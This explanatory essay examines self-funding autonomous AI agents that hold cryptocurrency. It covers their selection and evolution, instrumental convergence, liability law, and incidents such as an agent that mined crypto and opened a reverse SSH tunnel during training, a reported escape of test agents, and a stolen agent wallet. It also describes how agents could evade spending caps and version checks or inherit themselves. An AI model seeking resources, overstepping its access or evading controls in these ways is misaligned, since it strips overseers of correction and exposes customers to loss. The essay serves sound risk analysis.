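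The more profitable method might be writing better reports, but it might also be posting fake reviews or taking payment for reports that never arrive. Qu and colleagues warn that a single agent could discover that illegal work pays better and gradually shift to it. Selection could spread the same behaviour even if no agent discovered this, because copies that happened to cheat could afford to make more copies of themselves.

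Takedowns also select for copies that are harder to remove. Suppose 90 of 100 copies each run on a single server, while the other ten also keep a hidden backup. A campaign that eliminates 90% of the first group and 20% of the second leaves nine ordinary copies and eight with backups. It removes most of the copies but raises the share with backups from 10% to 47%, so a second campaign of the same kind would be much less effective.

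Selection among copies is stronger when each has its own wallet, because a copy that loses money runs out and stops. If copies share a wallet, the profitable ones pay the bills of the unprofitable ones, so bad methods last longer unless the software shuts those copies down.

### A new major transition?

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that debates about AI safety have neglected this process. It calls AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the paper's breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls.

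Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist, co-wrote a well-known book on the major transitions in evolution. In these transitions, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new kind of individual, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms. In an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warns of a new transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

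The warning rests partly on how quickly AI could evolve. According to the announcement, AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. An agent that had learned which customers pay on time could write that into the instructions for a new agent it creates, which would have this information from the start.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks it is much further off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares today's AI to domestic animals, which people breed for obedience and usefulness. Müller and colleagues see techniques like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions, as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests on which the versions succeed or fail, and that none of the versions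 reproduces in the wild.

He adds that a desire for self-preservation doesn't appear automatically as systems become more capable. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. In his view, such a desire has to come from direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

If each generation takes 50 days, as in the example, a thousand generations take 137 years. Even an agent with a profit of $10 a day would need almost 14 years for the same number. Spore.fun's agents reached only a fifth generation, and random changes to their settings file could hardly have created a new line of business.

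The calculation is less reassuring if agents can deliberately improve their offspring, since a single rewrite could change an agent more than many random mutations would. A developer may also make survival an agent's goal from the start, so selection wouldn't have to produce it.

Boudry's second argument in *What Does AI Want?* applies even less well to self-funding agents. The argument is that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on the result. That is true of an ordinary chatbot. But if an agent pays for its own copies and earns more by deceiving customers, deception also increases the number of copies.

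Customers might still help domesticate the agents, since people who pay for accurate reports help accurate agents multiply. Boudry argues similarly about ordinary AI that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. But customers can reward only what they notice, and they don't decide whether an agent reproduces. A population of self-funding agents would therefore fall between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

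*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues as evidence that AI can already copy itself. It acknowledges that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but argues that it makes the move to an ecosystem possible. Readers of Boudry's essay raised the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An escape could start an evolutionary process, but selection would also require the escaped agents to produce successive generations of varied copies.

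Boudry accepts that this will probably happen at some point, by accident or because someone intends harm. He expects an arms race rather than a permanent victory for the machines. Some computer viruses already change their own code, and for decades defenders have kept them from causing a global catastrophe. Müller and colleagues argue in the original paper that imperfect control would select for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Both expectations could hold, because resistance to control can increase even while defenders keep the population small.

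In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. For self-funding agents, one useful measure would be the number of successive generations that have covered their own costs. There appears to be no public record of an agent that funded a copy of itself from its customers' payments, and whose copy then did the same.

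## Would it stay under human direction?

Selection needs many generations of copies to change how agents behave, but a single agent can depart from its owner's purposes within days. Nobody approves the payments of an autonomous AI DAO, so human direction can only mean that people choose its goals and limits. *SoK* describes its highest level of autonomy in the same terms: people set high-level goals and constraints, and the agent makes the transactions. People can lose this remaining control in four ways:

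1. The agent pursues a bad goal, because its owner described the task carelessly or because training produced aims that nobody intended.
2. The agent makes a mistake while pursuing the right goal.
3. An outsider manipulates the agent.
4. The owner dies, loses the keys or loses interest, and the agent keeps running.

### Why almost any goal calls for money

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech give an example of a bad goal. If an owner tells an agent to get as many reposts as possible on X, the agent may learn that abusing people works best. They expect cryptocurrency to be a common shortcut of this kind, because money helps with many tasks.

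Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. An agent whose goal is to get trees planted and one whose goal is to translate old letters can both do more with $10,000 than with $100, because they can pay for labour or computing. Neither can do anything once someone switches it off. An agent that plans well enough to take this into account therefore has a reason to collect money and avoid being shut down, even if it doesn't value either for its own sake.

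The argument assumes that the agent compares long-term plans by how far they advance its goal. The argument is weaker if the agent has a finite goal, such as translating forty letters and then stopping, or if it gives more weight to its owner's wishes than to finishing the task. A self-funding business is close to the worst case, because its task never ends and it stops running when its money runs out.

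The usual objection is that present agents pursue money because people tell them to. The makers of Automaton and Spore.fun built the need for income into their agents. The OpenLife agents did little until the researchers changed the agents' instructions about survival, as we would expect if an agent's motives come mostly from its instructions.

The remedy depends on why the agent seeks money. A developer can delete an instruction to make money, but that won't help if the agent would seek money to pursue any other goal.

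### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best evidence against the objection comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The team trained ROME, an agent for programming tasks, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for new coins. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured server. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

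The agent had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer send commands back in. It had not been told to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

This is a bad goal in the broad sense, because training produced behaviour that nobody intended. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects", and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links them to warnings about instrumental convergence. Coins and outside access are the kinds of things the theory predicts an agent would seek.

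However, the logs don't show why the agent started mining. The account of the incident doesn't mention a wallet, an amount or any plan for the coins. If mining did nothing for the agent's tasks, it was a poor way to complete them. The agent might also have picked up such commands from the code it learned from and repeated them while trying things out. The case therefore shows that an agent can start mining without instructions, but not that it sought money as a step towards something else.

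The ROME incident also doesn't show an agent escaping. The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) overstates what happened, since a tunnel out of a server doesn't move the agent. According to Semafor, the alarms went off and ROME was stopped.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave a stranger all its tokens. Its maker, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, explains what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, an X account and access to trading tools. Strangers then created a token in its name, gave the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for it to receive trading fees.

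The agent developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X. The mistake followed from a software fault:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool was longer than the 200 characters the model provider allowed.
2. Pash had to start a new session. The agent's files survived, but anything it knew only from the old conversation was lost, including the fact that it already held tokens.
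3. The agent read its old conversations and picked up the habit again.
4. A stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly that amount of the token.
5. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, and assumed it had just bought them all. It sent them all.

Accounts differ on the gift's value. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, gives about $250,000, which matches a post by the agent. All three figures overstate what a sale would have raised, as valuations of other joke tokens do.

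Lobstar Wilde shows how an agent can make an expensive mistake without an attacker or a bad goal. Pash could restart the agent and change its files whenever he liked, so the case doesn't show an owner permanently losing control. The mistake didn't ruin the agent either. The publicity increased trading, which brought in fees, and by the end of the day its wallet held more than $300,000. An agent that sold reports and gave away its savings couldn't count on recovering the same way.

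The case is also some evidence that agents take their motives from instructions. Pash says he told the agent to be itself and have fun, and that it "wasn't interested in the money". ForkLog reports instead that he told it to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. On either account, the agent regularly gave money to strangers, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general drive to accumulate it. But the gifts also attracted attention, which brought in fees.

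### The theft from AIxbt

An outsider stole from AIxbt, the popular agent mentioned earlier, by manipulating it. Marino and Juels call the theft a command injection, which could suggest that someone tricked the agent with a public message. But according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker got into the dashboard that controlled the agent at 2:00 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200.

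The database presents these details as allegations. If they are right, the case is weak evidence about whether a stranger can persuade an agent to hand over its money, because the orders came through a channel the agent was supposed to obey. A more sceptical model might have flagged the orders as suspicious, but better security on the dashboard would have been a more direct defence.

The theft also shows a risk of human control, because any panel that lets an owner direct an agent can also let a thief direct it. Removing the panel would have prevented this theft but left the owner unable to correct the agent.

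### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates "categorically new" ways for AI to cause harm that don't arise with ordinary money. They name three, all due to properties of blockchains.

They call the first "autonomy", a narrower use of the word than the one so far, meaning that an agent can cause harm that nobody can stop or undo. The agent holds its money without a bank, and nobody can normally reverse a transaction or delete a contract. If an agent publishes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, the scheme can keep taking victims' money after someone has shut down the agent.

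If an agent uses ordinary money, a bank can freeze its account and often reverse a mistaken payment. Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt both lost cryptocurrency in payments that no bank could cancel. The difference is smaller for stablecoins, which the issuer can freeze, and some contracts can be shut down. It is clearest for a permanent contract, which nobody can shut down. A fraudulent website can do similar harm, but a hosting company can take it down.

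"Anonymity" comes from using addresses in place of names. Investigators may be unable to connect a fraud to the agent behind it, or even to tell that an agent was involved. Marino and Juels add that this could hide the scale of the problem, because nobody would know how many scams agents had carried out.

This category is only partly new. Banks have to identify their customers, but when an agent uses its owner's account, the bank may not know that software is making the payments. Most blockchains also publish every transaction, so investigators can see payments without a bank's cooperation. Marino and Juels accept that people can lose their anonymity when exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

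A smart contract can guarantee payment between parties who don't trust each other ("automaticity"), which makes it easier for an agent to find suppliers and accomplices. Allen and colleagues show how this could work with a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. Before the crime, the vandal locks a secret detail into the contract, for example that there will be a red balloon. Afterwards the vandal reveals the detail, a language model checks whether news reports mention it, and the contract pays if they do.

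Someone offering such a reward in ordinary money would need an intermediary to hold it, and an honest one would refuse. The contract relies on an outside service to run the language model and report the answer, and that service could refuse too. But Allen and colleagues point out that the service would need to know what the request was for, since a question about a red balloon looks harmless. They also warn that someone could set up a service that never refuses.

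Cash complicates the comparison with ordinary money because it is hard to trace, cash payments can't be reversed, and criminals have always used it. Software can't hand over a banknote, so an agent would need a person's help to pay in cash, but it can get some of the same advantages from cryptocurrency.

Marino and Juels respond to the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes, only committed by agents. They argue that the combination is new because agents can act on a much larger scale than people, make their own kinds of mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals. This is a good reason to expect more harm, and perhaps harm that is harder to stop, but a weaker reason to call the harm new in kind, because a person can already publish a permanent fraud, hide behind an address or post a reward. None of their opening examples (Lobstar Wilde, ROME and AIxbt) involved an agent hiring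 a criminal or successfully concealing its identity.

### When crime pays better

In Marino and Juels's main hypothetical, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. The instruction doesn't rule out fraud, so the agent can do this without having a bad goal of its own or misunderstanding what it was told.

Whether fraud would pay depends partly on how long the agent expects to keep running if it stays honest. Suppose the report seller can make $10 a day honestly or $40 a day by selling invented reports, but the fraud carries a 2% chance each day that someone shuts it down for good. The fraud would last 50 days on average and bring in $2,000. Honest work takes 200 days to earn as much, so it pays better only if the agent can expect to run for more than 200 days.

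An agent with three days of money left and few customers has much less to lose. The incentive to commit crimes is therefore strongest when an agent is close to bankruptcy, which is also when Automaton's software instructs it to look for any source of income. Automaton's constitution forbids fraud, so the outcome would depend on how reliably the agent follows that rule when it is nearly out of money. A developer could reduce the incentive by having the agent shut down in an orderly way while it still has some money.

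### Hiring people

An agent that can pay people can act in the physical world without a body. After its mistake, Lobstar Wilde hired strangers for what amounted to performance art. Pash reports that it sent a man to sit at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone, a woman in Málaga to ask someone on a beach what she was waiting for, and a man in Utah to climb a mountain. It paid each of them $500 and disqualified three others who had faked their evidence with AI-generated images or pictures from a search engine.

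Software at the centre was now paying people at the edges, which is how Buterin described a DAO. The tasks were harmless, but an agent could use the same method to commit a crime. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites Joshua Krook's analysis of an "AI criminal mastermind", an agent that divides an offence into small jobs and hires people through online labour platforms. Someone hired to collect a parcel or rent a room may not know what the job is for.

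People are still a partial safeguard, because anyone can refuse or report a job. The safeguard weakens as jobs become smaller and look more ordinary. Hiring is also expensive for an agent funded only by its earnings. Lobstar Wilde paid its hiring fees with money from its owner and token traders. By August, sami, the OpenLife agent, had reported total book sales that would cover a tenth of one of those fees.

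### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent keeps running after its owner dies unless something it depends on stops. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, by Botao Amber Hu and the artist Fangting, is a work of speculative design, which imagines an object from a possible future to explore the problems that object might cause. It describes agents whose owners have died, lost their keys or belonged to a DAO that fell apart, and calls these agents "feral", after domesticated animals that have returned to the wild.

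An owner approves an agent's goals and also notices and corrects odd behavior. Without an owner, the agent may change as its memory fills up, as it edits its own code, or as a company replaces the model it uses. Each change could be small, but nobody would compare the result with what its original owner wanted.

Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard dated 2035, under which every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. They then took turns attacking and repairing it, with language models helping on both sides:

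- If the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, a community of verified people votes on a new owner.
- Attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or hide a real death so that they can keep using the agent. Worse, a rule that transfers valuable agents on someone's death gives the heir a reason to kill that person.
- The designers require more witnesses, a waiting period in which a living owner can object, and stricter proof that heirs are human.
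- Finally, the agent hires people to pass the identity checks and creates a fictitious human heir. When its owner dies, it inherits itself.

This exercise is useful for finding weaknesses in a rule, but it isn't evidence that any of these things will happen. It also assumes an agent that nobody can shut down, which goes further than the record supports. It cites Spore.fun as a working example, but Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch. If the report seller's developer died today, the cloud account would probably lapse and the agent would stop.

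Some people might want their agents to keep running after they die. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a speculative project in which people use a website to draft instructions for such an agent. The website only simulates the agents. One participant wanted an agent to maintain their social media photos forever, retouching any bad ones.

In this design, the agent spends no more than the return on its inheritance. If it costs $10 a day to run and the money earns 4% a year after inflation, an inheritance of $91,250 would pay for it indefinitely. The agent would never have to find a customer, so it could not fail in the market as most of the agents described earlier did.

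### Can limits survive an agent that rewrites itself?

An agent that can change its own code can remove any limit that depends on that code. What matters is therefore who or what enforces each limit:

| Limit | What enforces it | If the agent rewrites its code |
|---|---|---|
| Written constitution | The agent's software supplies the text and the model interprets it | The new code can leave the text out |
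| Spending cap in the agent's software | The same software | The new code can remove the cap |
| Spending cap in a custodial wallet | The wallet company | The cap remains |
| Spending cap or circuit breaker in a smart contract | The blockchain | The limit remains, unless the agent can upgrade the contract |
| List of approved code versions | The key-management service | The new version can't get the key when it starts |

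A constitution can fail even if the agent never removes it. Lobstar Wilde regularly rewrote the file that defined its identity, adding ideas from whatever it had been reading. Hu and Long would prevent this by fixing the owner's will permanently at death while allowing the agent's memory and model to change. But a new model may interpret the same words differently, and the owner will not be alive to clarify them.

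Allen and colleagues expect safeguards inside the model to fall short as agents gain more independence, and recommend defences in the surrounding system. A spending cap in a smart contract is one example. If AIxbt's money had been in a contract that released at most one ether a day, the thief would have needed 56 days to take it all, and the owner would probably have noticed. A cap of $500 per payment would have saved most of Lobstar Wilde's tokens, provided the contract could price them reliably.

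However, a spending cap applies only to money held in the contract. An agent that can edit its sales page can create a new wallet and ask customers to pay there instead. The cap would then cover a shrinking share of the agent's income. A cap also doesn't restrict what the money is spent on, so an agent limited to $100 a day could still spend $36,500 a year on fraud.

The list of approved versions restricts changes to the program, but an agent can change its behaviour without changing its program. If it stores its instructions and memories as ordinary data, it can rewrite them and still match the approved fingerprint. A developer could include the instructions in the fingerprint, but not the memories, because an agent must be able to record new information to run a business for long.

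Marino and Juels suggest further controls, including human approval for unusual payments and wallets that need a human signature. They warn that agents might learn to deceive people into approving payments without looking closely. Even without deception, a person who approves hundreds of routine payments may stop checking them.

A circuit breaker in a smart contract needs less attention. It could stop all payments if more than a fifth of the balance leaves in one day, and the agent could not override it by editing its own code. But like a stablecoin freeze, the breaker stops only payments, and an attacker who triggered it could cut the agent off from its funds.

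Someone also has to decide when payments can resume. If the agent can reset the breaker, so can anyone who takes control of the agent. If only the owner can reset it, the owner keeps some control over an agent meant to be independent, and a false alarm after the owner's death would freeze the money permanently.

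## Should such agents be built, and who answers for them?

In February 2026, two days after Sigil Wen announced Automaton, Vitalik Buterin publicly told him the project was wrong. They disagreed about whether AI should have more freedom to act without people.

### The case for building them

Wen argued that a lack of permission, rather than of intelligence, now limits what AI can do. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* quotes him as saying that the internet is built on the assumption that its users are human, which keeps AI from acting in the real world. According to TBPN Digest, he said a person still has to hand over a password, sign in or authorise a payment before an AI can rent a server or buy a web address.

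Permission was an obstacle for the OpenLife agents, which needed people to open accounts for them. But the agent in Poland had its own money and a server and still found no customers.

TBPN Digest reports that Wen also thinks it is safer to build such agents in the open, where a community can watch how they develop, than in private. Outsiders who can read the code may well find faults that a company would miss or keep quiet about. However, they cannot read the accounts on Conway's closed server, and anyone who copies Automaton's code can delete its constitution. Developers could also publish the code without releasing agents that run on it, since researchers could test those agents in a closed environment.

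Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, took roughly that position. He wanted more experiments like Automaton, in controlled settings, but was uneasy that it was designed to survive rather than to finish a task. He also cited a defence by the technology executive Nader Dabit, who said that progress in cryptocurrency has often come from people who released something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. That is a good reason to tolerate experiments that put only the experimenter at risk, but a weaker one when strangers could lose money.

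### What the builders hope for

To learn why people want agents that nobody controls, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying them, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They found the interviewees by writing to known developers and asking them to suggest others. They also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a single industry summit.

The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell its tokens and leave. Another said that a trusted execution environment is the only way to assure depositors that nobody has tampered with the agent. Several developers distrusted companies that hold too much power. Others mentioned convenience, since an agent can carry out a group's policy without someone waking at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

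These are reasons to want an agent whose owner cannot cheat, but they don't show that the agent itself will behave well. One interviewee claimed that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Hu and colleagues, however, cite research on language models that deceive, make things up and follow instructions hidden in what they read. Sealing an agent also stops its owner from correcting such behaviour.

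A group that wants protection from a dishonest treasurer could use a multisig wallet instead, and its members could still stop a bad payment.

The study is useful for the range of motives it records, but it can't show how common each one is. Four of the 13 interviewees worked for companies that sell decentralised computing, which such agents would buy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to find people with similar backgrounds. They did not interview customers or anyone who had lost money to an agent.

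### Buterin's objection

According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, Buterin wrote that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world. He thought that for now this makes agents produce low-quality content instead of solving useful problems. He also thought that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, the longer distance raises the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity.

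Feedback distance is roughly how long an AI can keep doing something before a person notices and corrects it. Suppose the report seller starts inventing figures. If its developer checks the reports every evening, customers buy at most 40 bad ones before the developer can step in. If the developer checks every 90 days, customers could buy 3,600. If the developer has given up all control, they can't correct the agent however often they check.

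When customers can see an agent's faults, they give it feedback every day by not buying bad reports. A defender of such agents could point to this feedback, but it doesn't help people who never bought anything, such as an honest competitor whose business the agent damages with fake reviews.

Buterin's other complaint was that Wen's agents were not sovereign, because they relied on models run by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) reports that he cared more about whether outside political or commercial forces could influence an agent than about whether it had a wallet, which he did not regard as the test of decentralisation.

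Buterin's first complaint is about whether Wen's project was worth doing, and his second is about whether Wen had done what he claimed. He can hold both views, though they call for different remedies. A developer could answer the second complaint by moving the agent to an open-weight model in sealed hardware, but this would remove one of the companies able to stop the agent and so make the first complaint more serious.

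ChainCatcher reports that Buterin expects AI to grow exponentially regardless and thinks the task is to steer its development, not stop it. According to Wu Shuo Blockchain, he has argued since early 2025 for AI that strengthens people, like a "mech suit" for the mind, and against AI that replicates and acts alone. His own 2014 guide gave a self-expanding hosting business as an example of a benign autonomous agent. That program would have followed rules its author understood, whereas a language model can choose actions its developer never considered.

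Wen does not appear to have given a detailed public answer. He made his safety argument in an interview on the day Buterin's post appeared, so it may not have been a response.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that institutions serve people partly because they need them: companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can do well while people do badly, and people lose the bargaining power they would use to object. This can happen simply because each company or government chooses the cheaper or more effective option, without anyone planning it or any AI seizing control.

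COAI Research's *Position* connects this argument to Automaton. An ownerless agent does seem to take the process a step further, because it keeps its profits and spends them on more computing. When a company replaces its staff with AI, its profits still go to shareholders, who are ultimately people, and the state can tax them. Qu and colleagues add that agents which hire people could become "capital owners" that use human labour to keep themselves running, which reverses the usual purpose of a tool.

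Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly a reason to worry about AI in general, because companies' use of AI already affects far more workers than ownerless agents do. The OpenLife agents couldn't pay their own running costs, and all the agents described so far depended on human buyers, donors or token traders. Ownerless agents would make the problem worse only if they came to hold a noticeable share of the economy.

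Qu and colleagues respond to this kind of reassurance by arguing that rare systems can still matter, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. The comparison supports concern about fraud or theft, where one agent can do a lot of damage. It gives less support to concern about gradual disempowerment, which requires AI to replace people on a very large scale.

### Why liability falls on people

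A court can order a person or a company to pay compensation, but not software, because no legal system treats AI as a person with duties and property of its own. Qu and colleagues explain that liability therefore usually falls on those who develop, deploy or operate the AI. In the report seller's case, one developer wrote the program, launched it and pays for the cloud account, so a cheated customer would know whom to sue.

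Courts have been unreceptive to the idea that an AI should take the blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a fare. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the developers were liable.

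California has since put the principle into law. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was not foreseeable.

The main dispute over self-funding agents may become whether a developer could have foreseen the harm they cause. Qu and colleagues expect harm to become harder to trace to a particular person as an agent adapts and creates offspring. If the report seller's great-grandchild starts running a fake charity, the original developer could say that nobody could have predicted it. That defence would be stronger for a developer who set strict limits on the agent than for one who told it to make money by any means.

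People who operate an agent can become responsible for what others do with it. One developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that outsiders had launched a token connected with the developer's agent, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". Developers therefore have a reason to give up control, and courts have a reason to ask whether they did so to avoid liability.

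### When nobody can be named

If an anonymous developer launched the report seller, destroyed every means of controlling it and disappeared, a cheated customer would know the seller's blockchain address but have nobody to sue.

Hu and colleagues list four reasons why ordinary law is hard to apply to these agents. An agent operates across borders, so no one country's laws fully cover it. It is designed to resist outside control. Punishing the people who launched it may not stop it. It also isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it.

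Some legal tools don't require knowing the culprit's name. After hackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange LCX in 2022, a New York judge ordered the issuer of a stablecoin to freeze about $1.3 million at an address linked to the theft. The judge also let LCX's lawyers deliver the court papers by sending a token to that address. American prosecutors can go further and sue the property itself, without convicting anyone, through a procedure called civil forfeiture.

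Both tools work only if there is money that someone can seize. A victim would recover little from an agent that had already spent its earnings on computing or held them in ether under a key that nobody else knew. The victim might then seek compensation from the host or the model supplier, but a supplier that knew nothing of the fraud would have a good defence. The supplier would find it much harder to defend continuing to serve the agent after the victim had told it about the fraud.

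### Can members of a DAO be liable?

An autonomous AI DAO that has issued voting tokens may have more people behind it than it appears. The leading example is Ooki DAO, which ran software for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. Its founders first ran the business through a company, then handed control to token holders in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, alleged that they did this to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

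The CFTC sued the DAO in 2022 as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together without forming a company. It delivered the papers through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum, which the judge accepted after the regulator had also served the founders. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website to shut down.

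The judgment was against the DAO and did not order each token holder to pay. It is a weaker precedent than a contested ruling because nobody argued the other side. But it shows that a group can't escape a regulator simply by replacing its company with a smart contract.

Private lawsuits pose a more direct threat to members. In 2023 another federal judge in California let people who had lost money in a hack of the same project, then called bZx, pursue a claim that its token holders were partners in a business, who can be personally liable for all its debts. In 2024 a third judge allowed a similar claim against investors in Lido DAO, a large cryptocurrency service. Neither judge made a final ruling that the defendants had to pay.

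So the holders of an agent's tokens could face claims if they vote on how it spends its money or share its profits. A victim has a much weaker case against holders of tokens that carry neither right, such as most joke tokens. The report seller has no token holders, so its developer is the obvious defendant.

### Can a government sanction a smart contract?

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to hide stolen money. The sanctions covered the smart contracts themselves, which made it illegal for Americans to use them, and six users sued.

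In November 2024, a federal appeals court decided in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its authority under a statute that let it block the property of foreign people and organisations. The court reasoned that property is something people can own and exclude others from, and that these particular contracts were not property. Nobody could own, change or switch them off, because their developers had permanently given up the power to do so. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month a lower court set the designation aside and barred the government from enforcing it.

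The decision gives unstoppable agents only limited protection, because it interprets one statute, which Congress could amend, and covers only contracts that nobody can change. An agent based on a language model also needs a machine to run on, and someone owns that machine. The tokens in the agent's wallet are property even if a contract is not. A government could therefore still act against the agent's suppliers and its tokens.

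### The people who run the service

In the criminal case against Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, prosecutors alleged that he and his colleagues ran a business around the contracts by maintaining a website for users, promoting the service and profiting from it. Storm's lawyers argued that he had only written software and could not control what users did with it.

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, money laundering and sanctions violations, so prosecutors could retry him on those. In September he asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

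Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges of this kind over software that is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users and gives no third party control over their assets. A later administration could reverse this policy, and it doesn't protect a developer who commits fraud.

A developer's legal liability for a self-funding agent could depend as much on running a website for it or promoting it as on having written its code. The makers of the self-employed contract planned to give up control of it but still run a sales website. They had little to fear from money transmission law, because selling pictures isn't money transmission. A developer who did the same for an agent that moved customers' money would face more legal risk.

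### When does an agent need a money licence?

FinCEN's 2013 guidance applies to exchangers and administrators of virtual currency, not to people who only use it to buy goods or services. An exchanger is in the business of swapping virtual currency for ordinary money or other virtual currency. An administrator issues a virtual currency and can withdraw it from circulation. Both are generally money transmitters, which must register, check their customers and report suspicious activity.

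Further guidance in 2019 applied the same approach to software. If an automated program accepts value from one person and passes it to another, the rules can apply to the program, its owners or operators, or both, whether or not they make a profit.

| What the report seller does | Likely position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Accepts USDC for reports and spends it on computing | User |
| Swaps some of its own USDC for ether to pay for gas | User |
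| Takes a customer's USDC and forwards it to the customer's supplier | Probably a money transmitter |
| Exchanges customers' ether for USDC and charges a fee | Money transmitter |

An agent that only pays its own bills is therefore outside these rules. It could come under them without its developer noticing, for example if it started forwarding payments for other agents because that was more profitable than writing reports. It would then need to register, which only a person or company can do.

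### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to give software something close to legal personality under existing law. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American type of business whose owners, called members, are normally not liable for its debts. He described the method in 2014:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
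2. The person writes an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers assets to the company and resigns, which leaves it with no members.

The agent still wouldn't be a legal person, but it would control a company, which is one. The company could own the agent's server, sign contracts and sue a customer who didn't pay. Anyone the agent harmed could also sue the company.

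The last step is the difficult one, because many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, replied that legislatures wrote these provisions for temporary gaps, such as after a sole owner dies, and that courts would not read them as permission for companies that never have members. In a variant, two companies own each other so that each has a member, but a judge might regard this as the same way around the rule.

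Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in 2018 that software could control a company but objected to the consequences. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human owner to punish is an advantage. He also doubted that states would close the legal gap that allows them, because states compete for company registration fees.

No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by AI. Even if courts upheld such a company, it would need people for ordinary business. American banks generally ask a company to identify at least one person who controls it, and someone has to sign its tax return.

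Since 2021 Wyoming has let smart contracts manage an LLC, provided the contracts can be upgraded, while Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Those laws might not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person would be the company. Xia and colleagues still list legal frameworks for agents on blockchains among the field's open problems.

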